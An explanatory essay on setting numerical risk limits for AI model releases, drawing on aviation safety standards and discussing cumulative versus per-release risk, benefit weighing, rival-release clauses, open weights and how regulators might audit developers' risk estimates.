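People who want a numerical limit for AI often point to aviation's standard of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have at most one serious accident caused by system failures in ten million flight-hours. They assumed an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance by 100 to get one in a billion for each.

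AI has no accident record to start from and no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. If a fleet of aircraft flies 50 million hours a year, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour has a 5% chance of happening somewhere in the fleet each year. If a regulator applied the same limit to each hour of AI use, and people used a model for ten billion hours a year, the rule would permit about ten catastrophes a year. Each catastrophe could also do far more harm, because an AI-enabled epidemic could kill millions of people, while the worst aircraft accidents kill hundreds.

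Nobody could confirm such a small probability by testing alone. Testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a billion hours. Aircraft engineers avoid such long tests by testing components, adding independent backups and calculating the chance that everything fails together. Developers can't do the same for a neural network, which has no such components. The standard also deals with accidental failures, not with criminals who repeat whatever works.

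The regulators first set a total acceptable risk, then divided it among the things that could go wrong. This method is more useful than the figure itself. Current AI policies mostly judge each model separately, without setting a total acceptable risk.

### Ten releases that each pass

In an invented case, a regulator is concerned about AI-enabled attacks that kill more than 1,000 people. It allows each release to raise the yearly probability of such an attack by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The government has separately decided that all AI models together should not raise that probability by more than 0.5 points. Over two years, five companies release ten models, and each adds 0.08 points.

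| Releases so far | Added by the latest | Total added | Latest release within its limit? | Total within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 points | 0.08 points | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.08 points | 0.48 points | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 0.08 points | 0.56 points | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.08 points | 0.80 points | Yes | No |

Each of the ten releases passes comfortably, but together they add one expected attack every 125 years, when the government had wanted no more than one every 200 years. None of the ten assessments contains an error. Each included the earlier models in its baseline, so the risk those models had added was treated as background risk.

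The result can be even odder if the models are interchangeable. Suppose any one of the ten would raise the probability by the full 0.8 points, and the others would add nothing more. If all ten are due for release in the same month, each company can truthfully argue that holding back its own model would make no difference, because attackers would use one of the other nine. The marginal risk of each release is then zero, although the ten together add 0.8 points. Shapley values, which SaferAI used to divide an increase among several factors, would assign 0.08 points to each release, so the shares would at least add up to the total.

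Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, while research mostly examines companies one at a time. A regulator could respond by keeping a running total against a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of the ten models existed. In the example, it would refuse the seventh release. The seventh company would rightly object that its model is no more dangerous than the first. The regulator could instead divide the 0.5 points among ten expected releases, as aviation does with its 100 failures, and allow each release 0.05. All ten models would then need better safeguards. This is fairer, but the regulator has to guess how many releases are coming.

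Companies could also free part of the allowance by withdrawing old models. If the first company shuts down its model when it launches a replacement, the total doesn't rise. Unlike a separate limit for each release, a shared allowance would give companies a reason to do this.

### Benefits, rivals and open weights

A release can also prevent harm, but a limit based only on added harm would not account for this. For example, Astra's ability to find software flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them. Caputo and colleagues want decision-makers to weigh benefits alongside risks, but think benefits are still too hard to measure for a good comparison.

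Even rough estimates can help a developer choose between ways of releasing a model. Suppose a general release would add $60 million a year in cyber losses and prevent $100 million by helping defenders, for a net gain of $40 million. If the developer instead gave the strongest abilities only to defenders whose identity it had checked, the release would add $10 million in losses and prevent $80 million, for a net gain of $70 million. OpenAI chose this kind of arrangement for Astra. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code that proves a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% for approved defenders.

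Subtracting a release's benefits from its harms makes more sense for ordinary losses than for catastrophes. A regulator might accept a release that causes some fraud but prevents more, but preventing $100 million of fraud hardly makes up for a higher chance of an epidemic. Separate limits on net losses and on the probability of a catastrophe would prevent a reduction in ordinary losses from offsetting a higher risk of catastrophe.

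OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The argument for this clause is that holding back protects nobody if attackers already have an equivalent model. According to AI News, OpenAI would still keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm. The framework also requires OpenAI to check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. But this check tests marginal risk, and all ten interchangeable models in the example would pass it. If several companies adopt the clause, the industry norm can fall even while each company's safeguards remain slightly better than the norm.

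Nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason for delaying an open model in 2025 to run more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Under a shared allowance, an open model would take up its share for as long as anyone could run it. The developer also can't count monitoring users or closing accounts as reducing the risk, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The estimate should therefore assume that attackers have the model without safeguards, and it should cover tools they may combine with it in later years.

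The case for releasing a model's weights is strongest when similar open models are already public. Defenders, researchers and small companies gain a model they can inspect and adapt, while attackers gain little. The case is much weaker for the first open model at a new level of ability, because developers will use that release as the baseline to justify later ones.

### Who sets the limit and who checks the estimate

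Developers currently do most of both jobs. They know their models best, can test them first and can act within days, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra. They also earn the revenue from a release, while other people would bear most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, because the choice trades one group's safety against another's benefits. They also warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

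Suppose the limit is $100 million of added harm a year, and a risk model gives a 90% range from $16 million to $400 million. If the results follow a lognormal curve, the median is about $80 million, which passes, but the mean is about $129 million, which fails. The top of the range is four times the limit. If the regulator hasn't specified which of these numbers must stay below the limit, the developer can meet it by reporting the median, without falsifying anything.

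The regulator should decide whether to use the mean or the top of the estimated range before it sees any results. The mean suits a limit on expected harm. Using the top of the range gives developers an incentive to reduce uncertainty, since better evidence could lower the figure, but it would penalise an honest developer who reports a wide range and favour an overconfident one. An auditor would therefore have to check the width of the range as well as its centre.

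Auditors who have only public summaries can't change the doubtful assumptions in a risk estimate and see whether the release still passes. OpenAI withheld parts of its safeguards report, and the details of its biological scenarios, because attackers could use them. That is a good reason not to publish the material, but a regulator or auditor could read it in confidence and run this check.
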